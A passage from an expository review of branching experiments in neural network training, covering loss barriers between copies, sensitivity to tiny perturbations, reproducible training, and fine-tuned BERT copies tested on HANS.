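Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, used the same design to study what else changes in a network as its outcome settles. They trained a parent network, copied it at a chosen "spawn" time, and trained the copies, called children, on independent random batches. Most of their results are for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar set of photographs with 100 classes), but they found similar results with other image classifiers and another optimizer.

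The barrier between children fell close to zero once the parent had trained for two to five epochs, out of 160 or 200. This agrees well with Frankle and colleagues, since step 2,000 of their ResNet-20 run is about epoch 5. Fort and colleagues saw the same early drop when they also trained parents and children at a constant learning rate for 200 epochs, long enough for the distance between children to stop changing. So neither the usual reductions in learning rate nor a lack of training time can explain the drop.

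They describe these first few epochs as chaotic, meaning that the region where a child ends up is highly sensitive to the random choice of batches. They also tracked the network's neural tangent kernel, which gives, for any two images, how much a very small training step on one would change the network's output for the other. If the kernel stayed constant, a linear model could describe training. The kernel changed rapidly during the chaotic phase, then slowly and steadily once the barrier had disappeared.

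To measure how much the kernel had learned, the team trained a network normally up to a chosen epoch, then froze the kernel and continued training the corresponding linear model. After three or four epochs of normal training, the linear model's error was at most a third of its error with the kernel frozen at initialization. But the linear model matched a fully trained network only after 30 to 90 epochs of normal training, 15 to 45% of the total. The network had therefore settled on a region long before its kernel was good enough to match full training.

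Fort and colleagues found that the kernel and the barrier changed together in every network they examined, but they did not alter one to see whether the other changed. Rapid change in the kernel may make the outcome sensitive to noise, or something else about early training, such as large gradients, may cause both.

### What changes the timing

These 2020 findings were about image classifiers. Later work has confirmed the general pattern but not the specific points in training, which depend on the whole training recipe.

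Altıntaş, Bachmann and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Linear Mode Connectivity*, trained copies of one initialization with different training noise and changed the setup piece by piece. They began with simple networks that had hardly any barrier. With ordinary gradient descent at a moderate learning rate, an eight-layer network whose layers only multiply and add had a barrier of 0.06 percentage points. With Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step size for each weight separately, the same network had a barrier of 74 points. Networks that reuse the same weights across an image, as ResNets do, had higher barriers than similar ones that do not, and more complex images also raised the barrier.

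One of their results supports the idea that the early steps are decisive. A network with a single hidden layer, trained with Adam at a high learning rate, had a barrier of 2.9 points. When the team raised the learning rate gradually over the first 10 of 200 epochs and left the rest of training unchanged, the barrier fell to 0.2 points. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, found that the optimizer and a gradual increase in learning rate had similar effects when they disturbed a network's weights just once.

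Batch size matters as well. Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025), in *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, use an approximate formula for the strength of the noise from random batches:

g = η(N/B − 1)

where η is the learning rate, N the number of training images and B the batch size. With 50,000 images, a learning rate of 0.1 and batches of 128, g is about 39. With batches of 1,024 it is about 4.8, so the copies receive much weaker random pushes.

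Hepburn and colleagues tested this with a different source of noise. They trained two copies of one initialization on separate halves of the data, with the classes in the same order. Larger batches or lower learning rates shrank the barrier between ResNets until it disappeared, and deeper ResNets were less stable. Two small networks trained on halves of CIFAR-10 had no barrier in loss, yet networks between them were about 16 percentage points less accurate. The team attributes this mismatch to the networks overfitting their own training images. Frankle and colleagues measured classification error directly, so this mismatch does not affect their dates.

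In *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025) reproduced the branching experiment with ResNet-20, and with the much deeper ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100. The loss barrier again fell quickly as they branched later. They also measured the curvature, or how steeply the loss rises when the weights move slightly away from a point, and found a bump in it along the line between copies. This bump persisted to later branching times than the loss barrier did.

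A bump in curvature can keep networks apart even when the loss is flat. Imagine a valley with a level floor that is wide at both ends and narrow in the middle, and let the loss be

loss = ½ · s(y) · x²

where y is the position along the valley, x is the distance from the middle of the floor and s(y) is the steepness of the sides. Training noise keeps knocking the network sideways, so x fluctuates with variance T/s(y), where T is the strength of the noise. Whenever x is not zero, the loss is lower in places where the valley is wider, so each sideways knock is followed by a small push towards the wider part. The average push is proportional to T · s′(y)/s(y), where s′(y) is the rate at which the sides steepen along the valley. Without noise there is no push at all.

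Di Carlo and colleagues tested this by placing networks partway along a curved, low-loss path between two independently trained solutions and restricting further training to that path. The networks drifted back to the nearest end, even where the loss rose slightly on the way, and moved faster with smaller batches and higher learning rates. The researchers did not repeat this test on the line between two branches, where the only evidence for such a push is the curvature. If the same push operates there, two copies in one region will probably stay in their own parts of it, and noise after the "stable" point still determines which part each copy reaches. On this view, a network's region is settled first and its location within that region later.

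The first stage is also hard to recognise from the checkpoint alone. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), a thesis, includes a 2022 study in which Yunis and colleagues looked for a sign of it. They confirmed that the end points of several connected runs enclose a many-dimensional region of low loss, but simple measures of how bowl-shaped the loss was showed no obvious change when later training became bound to that region. Identical copies of the checkpoint keep returning to the region, so the checkpoint must contain whatever fixes it, although the usual summaries don't reveal this property. Researchers currently detect it as biologists detect hidden variables in cells, by running the same starting point more than once. The speed of the kernel may be a usable sign, because it settled when the barrier disappeared.

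*Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (August 2026) lists shared early training as one of two common settings in which a flat line connects networks. In the other, researchers reorder the units of one independently trained network to match another's. Flat lines allow engineers to average several networks into one that works. In *Model Merging*, Crisostomi (2026) develops a way to align networks with different initializations before averaging them. Copies trained from a stable checkpoint do not need this alignment.

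None of these studies branched a large language model during pretraining, so it is not known what fraction of training such a model would need to become stable. It is also unclear whether networks stabilize earlier or later as scale increases. The ImageNet networks took longer to settle than the CIFAR-10 ones, but the networks, images and training recipes all differed. Even fine-tuned language models can end in different regions of the loss landscape.

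### Different answers from connected networks

Two networks with a zero barrier between them can still give different answers, because a zero barrier means only that the error rate stays flat along the line from one to the other. Suppose network A misclassifies 8% of the images and network B misclassifies a different 8%. If one of B's mistakes appears each time one of A's disappears along the line, the error rate stays at 8% and the barrier is zero, although A and B disagree on 16% of the images.

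Frankle and colleagues counted such disagreements on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. Two copies of a pruned ResNet-20 from an unstable starting point disagreed on about 1,100 images, half the maximum possible at their 11% error rate. Copies from a stable starting point disagreed on about 350, or 21% of the maximum at their 8.5% error rate. The pruned copies from the stable starting point behaved much more alike, but hundreds of their answers still depended on the order of the training images.

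In full-sized networks, by contrast, the number of disagreements was about the same at nearly every branching step and had no visible relation to the barrier. Copies of a ResNet-20 branched at step 2,000 ended in the same region, but their individual answers differed about as often as those of copies branched at step 0.

Fort and colleagues, however, found that copies of full-sized networks became more alike as the spawn time moved later. Their measure divides the share of images on which two networks disagree by the share expected if the networks made their mistakes independently. For two networks with 8% error and ten classes, independent mistakes would produce disagreement on about 15% of images, so actual disagreement on 6% gives a distance of 0.4. The distance fell steeply over the first few epochs of spawn time and then stayed above zero. It is unclear why the two teams' results conflict.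 Both trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with nearly the same recipe, and the correction for error rate should matter little when the copies are about equally accurate. Both found that copies in the same region still give different answers to some images.

Yunis and colleagues reached the same conclusion with larger groups of networks. Networks at the end points of one connected region shared only some of their correct predictions, even when each was highly accurate, and networks from different regions shared even fewer. Kwok and colleagues also found that networks with no barrier between them differed in their internal activity.

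Connected networks share more mistakes than unconnected ones. In Hepburn and colleagues' experiments, two ResNets from the same region gave the same wrong answer on 19.7% of test images, compared with 10.5% for ResNets from different initializations. Shared mistakes make combining networks less useful. A majority vote was right 71.2% of the time among connected networks and 77.5% among the others. The comparison probably overstates the similarity of ordinary branches, because the connected group included networks taken from the line between two trained ones.

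Researchers can also use the disagreements between branches to estimate how much chance affects each image's label, much as they use mixed clones for cells. If only two labels are in contention for an image and a branch picks the first with probability p, the mixed-clone formula gives a probability of 2p(1 − p) that two branches disagree. The 350 disagreements among 10,000 images could mean that 7% of the images had a 50% chance of receiving either label, or that about 19% had a 90% chance of receiving one label and a 10% chance of receiving the other, with the labels of the remaining images already determined in both cases. Two branches are not enough to distinguish these possibilities, but a researcher can train another 20 from the same checkpoint and count the labels that each image receives, whereas a biologist is limited to the surviving sister cells in each clone.

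## Branching training runs with one small change

When Frankle and colleagues branched a checkpoint, they trained each copy on its own random batches from the split to the end of training. If two copies finished far apart, the checkpoint may have been so sensitive that any small difference would have separated them, or thousands of different batches may have pushed them apart step by step. A researcher can distinguish these causes by copying a checkpoint, changing one copy slightly, and training both copies on the same batches in the same order. Any large difference at the end must then have come from that one small change.

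A simplified model shows why the two designs can give different answers:

d(t+1) = a · d(t) + e(t)

Here d(t) is the difference between the copies at step t, a is the factor by which a training step magnifies or shrinks an existing difference, and e(t) is the new difference added by giving the copies different batches. If both copies get the same batches, e(t) is zero and the difference after T steps is a^T · d(0). After 200 steps, a difference of 1 shrinks to less than a billionth if a = 0.9, and a difference of 0.00001 grows to about 1,900 if a = 1.1. If the copies get different batches, they stay apart even when a = 0.9, because every step adds a new difference. For random additions of typical size 1, the difference settles at about 2.3. The one-change design therefore measures a alone, while the 2020 design measures the combined effect of a and e.

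In a real network, a varies with the step and with the direction of the change, and the copies stop moving apart once they are about as far apart as training allows. Still, using different batches at every step should separate two copies at least as much as a single change of similar size. Kwok and colleagues tested this with ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. A single change about as large as one step's training noise produced lower barriers than using independent batches from the same step onwards.

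Biologists have no equivalent of this experiment, since they cannot replay the random movement of a cell's molecules.

### Replaying a run exactly

For the comparison to work, the copies must differ only in the chosen change. They need the same batches, random image cropping, learning rates and optimizer state. They also need the same rounding, which is the hardest to arrange. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 gives 1.00 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. Graphics processors split long sums among thousands of parallel threads, and the order of the additions can change between runs.

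Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, measured how rounding differences affect training. In one test, the order of additions in a common software library changed the output of a single operation by 0.003%. They then trained 100 small image classifiers (ResNet-14 on CIFAR-10) that differed only in this rounding. The networks' accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.22 percentage points, and pairs of networks disagreed on an average of 10.5% of test images. When they instead gave 100 networks different initial weights, the figures were 0.23 points and 10.7%. Turning off the variable rounding slowed the library by about 15%.

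Most machine learning software has a deterministic mode that fixes the order of additions, but this guarantees identical results only on the same machine with the same software. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025), for example, describes a method that replays language model training exactly. The method fixes the seeds, software settings and checkpoint, and the paper does not claim that it works on other hardware. It generally cannot replay conventional training runs, because the necessary records do not exist.

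Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, went further. They trained a language model with 1.61 billion weights on 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), using 48 graphics processors, and arranged the run so that anyone can recompute any of its 80,957 steps on a single ordinary computer and get exactly the same bits. This took three main measures:

- **Data stream.** The training text is one numbered sequence of passages that depends only on the dataset and the seed. Processor r out of R takes the passages whose numbers leave remainder r when divided by R, so a cluster of any size reads the same passages at each step.
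- **Optimizer memory.** The team saved the optimizer's running averages in 32-bit precision, although the weights themselves have only 16 bits, so a replay can restore the averages exactly.
- **Arithmetic.** Every type of processor adds numbers in one fixed order, rounds products in the same way and treats extremely small numbers as zero. The team also computes each random number directly from the seed and its position in the sequence, because different processors generate different random numbers from the same seed.

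The team recorded a digital fingerprint of the whole state at every step. Engineering problems forced several restarts from earlier checkpoints, and the team compared the fingerprints of the repeated steps to confirm that the restarted run matched the original. The main drawback was that training on the full cluster was about five times slower than with standard software.

Donaghy and colleagues built this system so that outsiders could check that the training used only the declared data, but it would also suit branching experiments. They released a checkpoint for every 100 steps, so a researcher could reach any step by replaying at most 99 steps. Replaying would be slow, because a typical step took 28 seconds on all 48 processors, or more than 20 minutes of work for a single processor.

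The branching experiments so far have needed only ordinary determinism, because researchers can run both copies on the same hardware. As a control, Kwok and colleagues trained two copies without changing either, and the finished networks were identical.

### One weight at the start of training

Summers and Dinneen tested the smallest change to a weight that a computer can represent. They picked one weight at random in the first layer of a ResNet-14 and changed its last binary digit, which might turn −0.0066514308 into −0.0066514313. They then trained the network exactly as before. Its accuracy differed from the original's by 0.18 percentage points after one epoch, 2.33 after two and 10.42 after three, though both networks finished at about 90%. Across many repetitions, changing a single digit produced roughly as much variety among the finished networks as using different initial weights or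 different batches. Different sources of noise therefore have similar effects, since training amplifies even small changes to the weights. The effect requires a network with more than one layer. A linear model with a single changed digit stayed close to the original throughout training.

Kwok and colleagues asked how this sensitivity changes during training. They trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 for 25,000 steps, and at various points they:

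1. made two copies of the network;
2. added a small change to one copy;
3. trained both copies to the end on identical batches with identical image augmentation;
4. measured the loss barrier between the two finished networks.

The team used two kinds of change. A batch perturbation moves the weights in the direction of one extra training step on new images, and a Gaussian perturbation moves them in a random direction. They measured each change relative to the network's initial weights, so a 1% change is a hundredth as large as those weights taken together.

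At the start of training, a change of 0.01% reliably led to a large barrier, and applying this change to a single weight was enough. At 0.5% of the way through training, or about step 125, the same changes led to much lower barriers. Halfway through training, only changes of about 10% produced any barrier.

These results add detail to a 2020 finding by Frankle and colleagues that ResNet-20 became stable to training noise after 3% of training. Most of the network's sensitivity to a tiny perturbation had disappeared well before that. The network also became more robust after the point where the earlier test classified it as stable, which that test could not detect because the size of training noise is fixed.

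Early in training, the direction of the change hardly mattered, which suggests that the sensitivity came mainly from the network's state. Later, networks were less affected by random changes than by batch perturbations of the same size. A checkpoint that is robust to one kind of disturbance may therefore be less robust to another.

### Real differences or reordered units

The barriers might have been an artefact, because two copies could have learned the same thing with their units in a different order. Kwok and colleagues tested this with a program that reorders one network's units to bring its weights as close as possible to the other's. Reordering the units did not lower the barriers.

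The program finds good orderings of the units but not always the best one, so a better method could still remove the barriers. Kwok and colleagues consider this unlikely, because the same kind of program partly removes barriers between networks that started from different random weights. They also compared the networks' internal activity with a measure that ignores the order of the units. Copies with higher barriers between them differed more in their activity, so the barriers probably reflect real differences in what the copies learned.

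### Not quite a butterfly effect

Kwok and colleagues named their study after the butterfly effect, the idea that a butterfly's wingbeat could change the weather weeks later. In the standard mathematics of chaos, a small difference grows exponentially:

d(t) = d(0) · e^(λt)

where λ is the rate of growth. A difference a thousand times smaller then reaches any given size later, by a fixed delay of ln(1000)/λ. Kwok and colleagues tracked the distance between copies and the barrier throughout training, and neither grew exponentially. The curves for changes of different sizes were nearly indistinguishable, without the delays that the formula predicts.

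An early burst of growth could explain this. A different team changed the weights of a language model much larger than ResNet-20 by one part in a million, and the difference grew more than 20,000-fold in three steps, by a measure that covers the weights and the optimizer's next update. If growth is that fast and then levels off, measurements over a whole run would mostly show the slow part. This is only a possible explanation for ResNet-20, because that experiment used a different model and optimizer.

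### Warm-up, width and batch size

Kwok and colleagues varied the training recipe to see what made the networks more stable. As in Altıntaş and colleagues' experiments, Adam made them less stable, and lengthening the warm-up (the initial gradual rise in the learning rate) from 2% to 20% of training made them more stable. A network with fewer but wider layers was the most stable. Even the wider network with the longer warm-up had barriers when the team changed it at the start of training.

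The evidence on batch size is contradictory. The main text of the study and Kwok and colleagues' conference poster both report that batches four times larger improved stability and that weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step, reduced it. An appendix reports the opposite for both batch size and weight decay. Hepburn and colleagues' results support the finding that larger batches improve stability. In Kwok and colleagues' test, the networks with larger batches also trained for 10,000 steps instead of 25,000, so batch size was not the only difference.

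### Longer pretraining and fine-tuning

If networks become more stable as they train, fine-tuning from a pretrained network should be very stable. Kwok and colleagues found this in image classifiers. They pretrained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10, and also did the reverse. When fine-tuning began from a late checkpoint, even a 1% change at the start left barriers close to zero. A network fine-tuned after only 0.24% of pretraining was about as sensitive as one trained from scratch.

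Language models did not always follow this pattern. MultiBERT is a set of copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, with checkpoints saved throughout pretraining. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints from steps 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million on five language tasks. On two of them, the checkpoint with the most pretraining had the highest barriers. They found the same tendency in OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, which they fine-tuned on school mathematics problems after 4 billion, 1.5 trillion and 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. One image model also became less stable with extra pretraining, with barriers ten times higher than those of a similar model without it.

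Kwok and colleagues suggest that long pretraining may fit a model so closely to its original data that it becomes brittle. Part of their evidence is that, before fine-tuning, the final MultiBERT checkpoint was less accurate than the earlier ones on the two tasks, scoring 44% against 52 to 54% on one of them. Both tasks have two possible answers, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time, and these scores reveal little about what the models knew. After fine-tuning, the final checkpoint was the most accurate on the task where it had scored 44%, despite its lower stability. It reached 91%, compared with 84% for the earliest checkpoint.

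### The optimizer's memory as part of the state

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, applied the one-change design to language models during pretraining. They used AdamW, a variant of Adam common in language model training. For each weight w, Adam keeps two running averages, called moments. The first, m, averages recent gradients, and the second, v, averages their squares. Leaving out weight decay and a correction for the first steps, each update is

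m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g
v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²
w ← w − η · m / (√v + ε)

where g is the gradient on the current batch, η is the learning rate, β₁ and β₂ set how slowly the averages change, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Take two copies of a network in which a certain weight is identical and receives the same gradient, g = 1. If β₁ is 0.9 and m is 1 in the first copy, m stays at 1 and the weight goes down. If m is −1 in the second copy, it becomes −0.8 and the weight goes up. The copies move in opposite directions even though their weights and data match.

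For a researcher who records only the weights, the moments are therefore a hidden variable in the biologists' sense.

Liu and colleagues trained a small language model, with 76.8 million weights, on web text for 5,000 steps and saved ten checkpoints. From each checkpoint, they ran two copies on identical batches after adding random noise to one copy's weights, first moments or second moments. The noise was usually 0.00001 times the size of the part they changed. After 200 steps, they compared the updates that the two copies were making:

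update difference = ‖u′ − u‖ / ‖u‖

where u is the original copy's update and u′ is the changed copy's. The measure is 0 when the copies move identically, and about 1.4 when the updates are equally large and point in unrelated directions.

Averaged over the checkpoints, this difference was 0.505 after a change to the weights, 0.507 after a change to the optimizer's first moments (m) and 0.529 after a change to its second moments (v). Disturbing the optimizer's moments therefore mattered about as much as disturbing the network's weights. For v, noise of 0.0001 drove the copies' weights much further apart than noise of 0.00001 did, while for the weights and m the size of the noise made little difference. This may be because the values of v vary enormously from weight to weight, so noise scaled to the whole set can swamp the smallest values, and v is in the denominator of the update.

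### Step 2000 and step 4000

The effect of a change depended heavily on when the team made it. After a change of 0.00001 to the weights at step 2000, the update difference 200 steps later was 0.960, so the copies' updates were almost independent. The same change at step 4000 gave a difference of 0.039.

The changed copy from step 2000 predicted a different most likely next token in 35.7% of cases and gave different answers to 16.2% of benchmark questions. When both copies wrote 64 tokens in response to each of 128 prompts, always taking the most likely next token, only 0.8% of the texts were identical. Over the same 200 steps, the loss on held-out text stayed almost unchanged, and differences in loss were below 0.06 nats throughout these experiments. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, 28 of 200 answers changed but accuracy stayed at exactly 56%. Each question has two options,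 so 14 answers went from wrong to right and 14 from right to wrong.

The contrast between the checkpoints persisted when the team trained the copies for 1,000 steps:

| After 1,000 further steps | Changed at step 2000 | Changed at step 4000 |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely next token differs | About 27% | 1 to 1.5% |
| Generated texts identical | 0% | 75% |
| Benchmark answers unchanged | 87% | 99% |

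The loss barely reflects these differences because many predictions are nearly tied. If a model gives one word a probability of 0.40 and another 0.39, a tiny change can swap them. The loss there changes by about 0.025 nats, up or down, and such changes largely cancel over thousands of predictions. In generated text the swaps add up, because each token depends on the earlier ones. With an independent 1% chance of a swap at each token, 53% of 64-token texts would remain identical.

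### Other seeds and a larger model

To find sensitive checkpoints without branching from each one, Liu and colleagues calculated a score that estimates how much one training step magnifies a small difference. They repeated the experiment with two more seeds and tested the highest- and lowest-scoring checkpoints of each run. The learning rates in the table follow from the training schedule, in which the rate rose for the first 1,000 steps and then fell along a cosine curve to a tenth of its peak.

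| Seed | Checkpoint | Step | Learning rate (share of peak) | Update difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Highest score | 2000 | 87% | 0.960 |
| 1 | Lowest score | 4000 | 23% | 0.039 |
| 2 | Highest score | 1500 | 97% | 0.957 |
| 2 | Lowest score | 5000 | 10% | 0.021 |
| 3 | Highest score | 3500 | 38% | 0.236 |
| 3 | Lowest score | 5000 | 10% | 0.022 |

The sensitive checkpoint came at a different step in each run, so Liu and colleagues conclude that sensitivity does not follow a fixed schedule. The learning rate could explain much of the pattern more simply. The update difference was close to 1 where the learning rate was near its peak, intermediate at 38%, and tiny at 23% and below. Across the ten checkpoints in the first run, the final update difference correlated at 0.984 with the learning rate and 0.640 with the score.

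The team also compared checkpoints from different seeds at the same step, with nearly equal learning rates and losses. Among ten such pairs, the checkpoint with the higher score typically had an update difference only 0.003 larger. The score was still somewhat related to how quickly the copies separated, but it did not consistently improve predictions for a held-out seed. Checkpoints clearly vary in sensitivity, but the score adds little information beyond the learning rate and the stage of training. These two are hard to separate because the learning rate fell steadily for most of each run. A run with a learning rate 20% lower throughout showed a similar contrast, but its learning rate rose and fell on the same schedule.

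Liu and colleagues also continued pretraining a 1.485-billion-weight version of OLMo-1B for 2,000 steps on new text. Small changes again altered outputs without visibly altering the loss, but the effect was much weaker. After 200 steps, the most likely next token differed in 2.3% of cases on average, and 66% of generated texts were identical. The figures were almost the same after 1,000 steps. The effect may have been weaker because OLMo had already been trained for far longer, or because its peak learning rate was a fortieth of the small model's.

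### Changed data instead of a changed state

For comparison, the team left some checkpoints unchanged and trained the two copies on different batches. In the small model, the update difference was then about 1.43 at every checkpoint, close to the √2 expected for two unrelated directions of equal length. The loss on held-out text differed by about 0.5 nats, many times more than after any change to the state. With different batches, step 4000 looked as sensitive as step 2000, and the difference between the two checkpoints was visible only when the copies shared their data.

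In a version of the OLMo experiment that used another optimizer, Muon, for most of the weights, different data did become less disruptive as training went on. The most likely next token differed in 13.3% of cases when the runs branched at step 250, 8.7% at step 1000 and 3.0% at step 2000. A single change to the state never altered that token in more than 1.9% of cases. So for a large model that has already had long pretraining, the choice of later data seems to matter considerably more than a small change to the checkpoint.

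### The price of stability

Liu and colleagues tried to remove the sensitivity by retraining the small model with a gentler optimizer during its most sensitive periods. They lowered the learning rate, weakened the first moments, slowed the changes in the second moments and capped the size of each update. With the gentler optimizer, a change to the weights at step 2000 altered the most likely next token in 0.83% of cases instead of 35.7%, and 88.3% of generated texts were identical instead of 0.8%.

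The final loss rose from 3.92 to 4.03 nats, so the model gave the correct next token about 10% less probability on average. A stronger version cut the update difference further, from 0.227 to 0.137, but raised the loss to 4.14. *Chaotic Dynamics are Intrinsic to Neural Network Training with SGD* reports a similar trade-off for ordinary gradient descent, where removing the directions in which small differences grow made the trained networks perform worse.

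Most of the benefit came from the gentler training itself. When the team timed the same amount of damping by gradient size instead of by their score, the most likely next token differed in 0.76% of cases and the loss was practically the same. Score-based timing did better on one measure, with a share of identical generated texts 7.8 percentage points higher.

### Why the two pictures differ

Kwok and colleagues found that ResNet-20 lost most of its sensitivity within the first few hundred steps. Liu and colleagues' language model was still highly sensitive 40% of the way through training. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments differed in at least four ways.

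One difference is that Kwok and colleagues measured barriers between finished networks, while Liu and colleagues counted changed predictions. Two networks with no barrier between them can still disagree on many inputs, as the copies branched from stable checkpoints in 2020 did. The choice of measure matters a lot even for image classifiers trained by ordinary gradient descent. Summers and Dinneen trained 100 networks identically for a number of epochs and then gave each one its own training noise. The spread in final accuracy was nearly as large when the noise began after 50 of the 500 epochs as when it began at the start, and it shrank only gradually for later starts. By epoch 50, a barrier test would probably have classified the networks as stable.

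The models also differ. An image classifier that is nearly 90% accurate has relatively few close calls, whereas a language model chooses among thousands of tokens at every position and often gives several of them similar probabilities. The phrase "40% of the way through training" is also misleading, because the small language model read only about 655 million tokens in its whole run, less than 0.2% of what OPEN-1B read. Even its last checkpoint might count as early in the training of a large model. OLMo-1B had already finished pretraining and responded weakly, which fits this reading. Kwok and colleagues' fine-tuning results fit it less well, because more pretraining made the same family of models less stable.

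The optimizer probably contributes too. Kwok and colleagues found that Adam made ResNets less stable, and Liu and colleagues used AdamW.

Finally, the two studies compared copies at different times. Kwok and colleagues compared them at the end of training, after the learning rate had fallen. Liu and colleagues compared them after 200 to 2,000 steps, in some cases while the learning rate was still high. If large steps keep two copies moving around within one region, their predictions could differ widely then, but the barrier between the finished networks could still be close to zero.

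However, the learning rate cannot explain the early drop in barriers. In Kwok and colleagues' runs, sensitivity to tiny changes fell while the learning rate was still rising, and Fort and colleagues saw the same early drop with a constant learning rate. The network may therefore first settle into a region, which would show up as a lower barrier. After that, the size of the training steps may largely determine how far a small difference spreads within the region and how many individual predictions it changes. Di Carlo and colleagues' finding that networks tend to stay in their own part of a region is compatible with this account.

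Neither team ran the experiment that would test it. That would require training Liu and colleagues' copies from step 2000 to the end and measuring the barrier between them. A second run at a constant learning rate would show whether individual predictions still become less sensitive as the model learns, or only when the steps get smaller.

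## Fine-tuning many copies of one pretrained model

Fine-tuning several copies of a pretrained network on the same data is a branching experiment, with the pretrained network as the checkpoint. The earlier branching experiments measured how far apart the finished networks were, but did not sort them into types as biologists sort mature cells. For some language tasks, researchers have written tests that allow a similar sorting, because networks that perform equally well on ordinary data answer these tests differently if they rely on different strategies.

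### One hundred copies of BERT

In the best-known experiment, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, then one of the strongest language models, on natural language inference. The training data, MNLI, consists of sentence pairs labeled "entailment" if the second sentence follows from the first, "contradiction" if it conflicts with the first, and "neutral" otherwise. Each copy had a new output layer to choose among the labels, and training changed both this layer and BERT itself. The team varied only the output layer's initial weights and the order of the training examples.

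On new pairs of the same kind as the training data, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the 9,815 pairs. All 100 copies were right on 6,526 pairs, and all 100 were wrong on 526.

This narrow range is close to what independent chance would produce, so by this measure all the copies had essentially the same fate. If two copies disagree on 6.9% of pairs, and the outcome on each disputed pair is random and independent, the copies' accuracy should have a standard deviation of about 0.19 percentage points. A hundred copies would span about 0.9 points, compared with the actual span of 1.2.

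### A test for a shortcut

McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on HANS, which McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) introduced in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. HANS targets a weakness in the MNLI data, where the correct label is usually "entailment" if every word of the second sentence also appears in the first. The training set has 2,158 pairs that fit this rule and 261 that break it. In 133 of those exceptions, the first sentence contains a negation that the second lacks, so a network could handle them with another shortcut. A network can therefore do well on MNLI by checking for shared words while making little use of sentence structure.

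HANS contains thousands of sentence pairs generated from templates. This shortcut, or one of two narrower versions of it, gives the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the other half. One pair is "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". The words are the same, but the first sentence can be true when the second is false. A network that relies on shared words wrongly answers "entailment", while one that keeps track of who visited whom answers correctly.

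Random guessing would score 50% on the pairs where the shortcut fails, and a network that always used the shortcut would score 0%. On the pairs that test word overlap, the 100 copies ranged from 5% to 55%, with a mean of 28%. The results varied by sentence type:

| Type of pair | First sentence | Second sentence (does not follow) | Lowest copy | Highest copy | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped roles | The doctor visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctor. | 0% | 66% | 19% |
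| Preposition | The tourist by the manager saw the artists. | The artists saw the manager. | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Relative clause | The actors saw the author who the judge advised. | The author saw the judge. | 9% | 67% | 33% |
| Conjunction | The doctors saw the athlete and the judge. | The athlete saw the judge. | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| Passive | The student was stopped by the doctor. | The student stopped the doctor. | 0% | 4% | 1% |

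Independent chance cannot explain this spread. HANS has 1,000 pairs of each type, so if every copy had a separate 19% chance of getting each swapped-role pair right, the copies' scores would have a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. The observed standard deviation was 17 points. Each copy's answers to different pairs were therefore correlated, as they would be if each network had learned its own way of processing sentences.

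The table also shows that changing the seed had a limited effect. Nearly every copy failed on the passive pairs, and none of the 100 seeds produced a network that understood them.

Scores on swapped roles varied widely among the 100 copies, and the 0% that BERT scored in the original HANS study was the bottom of that range. One copy's score may not represent its architecture, so a researcher comparing two architectures on a test like this needs many fine-tuned copies of each.

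### Groups of connected networks

McCoy and colleagues suggested that the loss has many low points that fit the training data equally well, and that small chance differences determine which one a copy reaches. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) tested this idea on the same 100 networks by measuring the loss along the straight line between the weights of each pair.

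They found that the usual barrier was not sensitive enough, because it compares the highest loss on the line only with the loss at the ends. Suppose the losses at five evenly spaced points are 0.60, 0.40, 0.55, 0.40 and 0.60. The loss never rises above 0.60, so the barrier is zero, although there is a clear bump between two dips. Juneja and colleagues therefore used the largest barrier on any part of the line, which they call the convexity gap:

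gap(A, B) = max over points P and Q on the line from A to B of barrier(P, Q)

In the example, the gap is 0.55 − 0.40 = 0.15.

The team used the gap between each pair of networks to group the networks by spectral clustering. This method treats a small gap as a strong tie and looks for a division that cuts few strong ties. The clustering used only losses on ordinary MNLI pairs, with no HANS scores. It divided the 100 networks into groups of 88 and 12.

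On the HANS pairs where word overlap misleads, the larger group averaged 30.1% and the smaller group averaged 9.6%. All 12 networks in the smaller group scored below about 16%. On MNLI, the larger group averaged 84.4% and the smaller group averaged 83.9%.

Another part of HANS tests a narrower shortcut, assuming that any complete clause in the first sentence must be true. For example, "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not imply "The artist slept". Networks that avoided this mistake tended to belong to the smaller group. A network has to recognise "the artist slept" as a clause to be misled in this way. Juneja and colleagues concluded that the larger group used sentence structure, sometimes wrongly, while the smaller group treated a sentence more like an unordered set of words.

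In this case, the regions were informative about behaviour on unfamiliar sentences, which a barrier alone does not guarantee. The researchers could detect the regions without having any such sentences.

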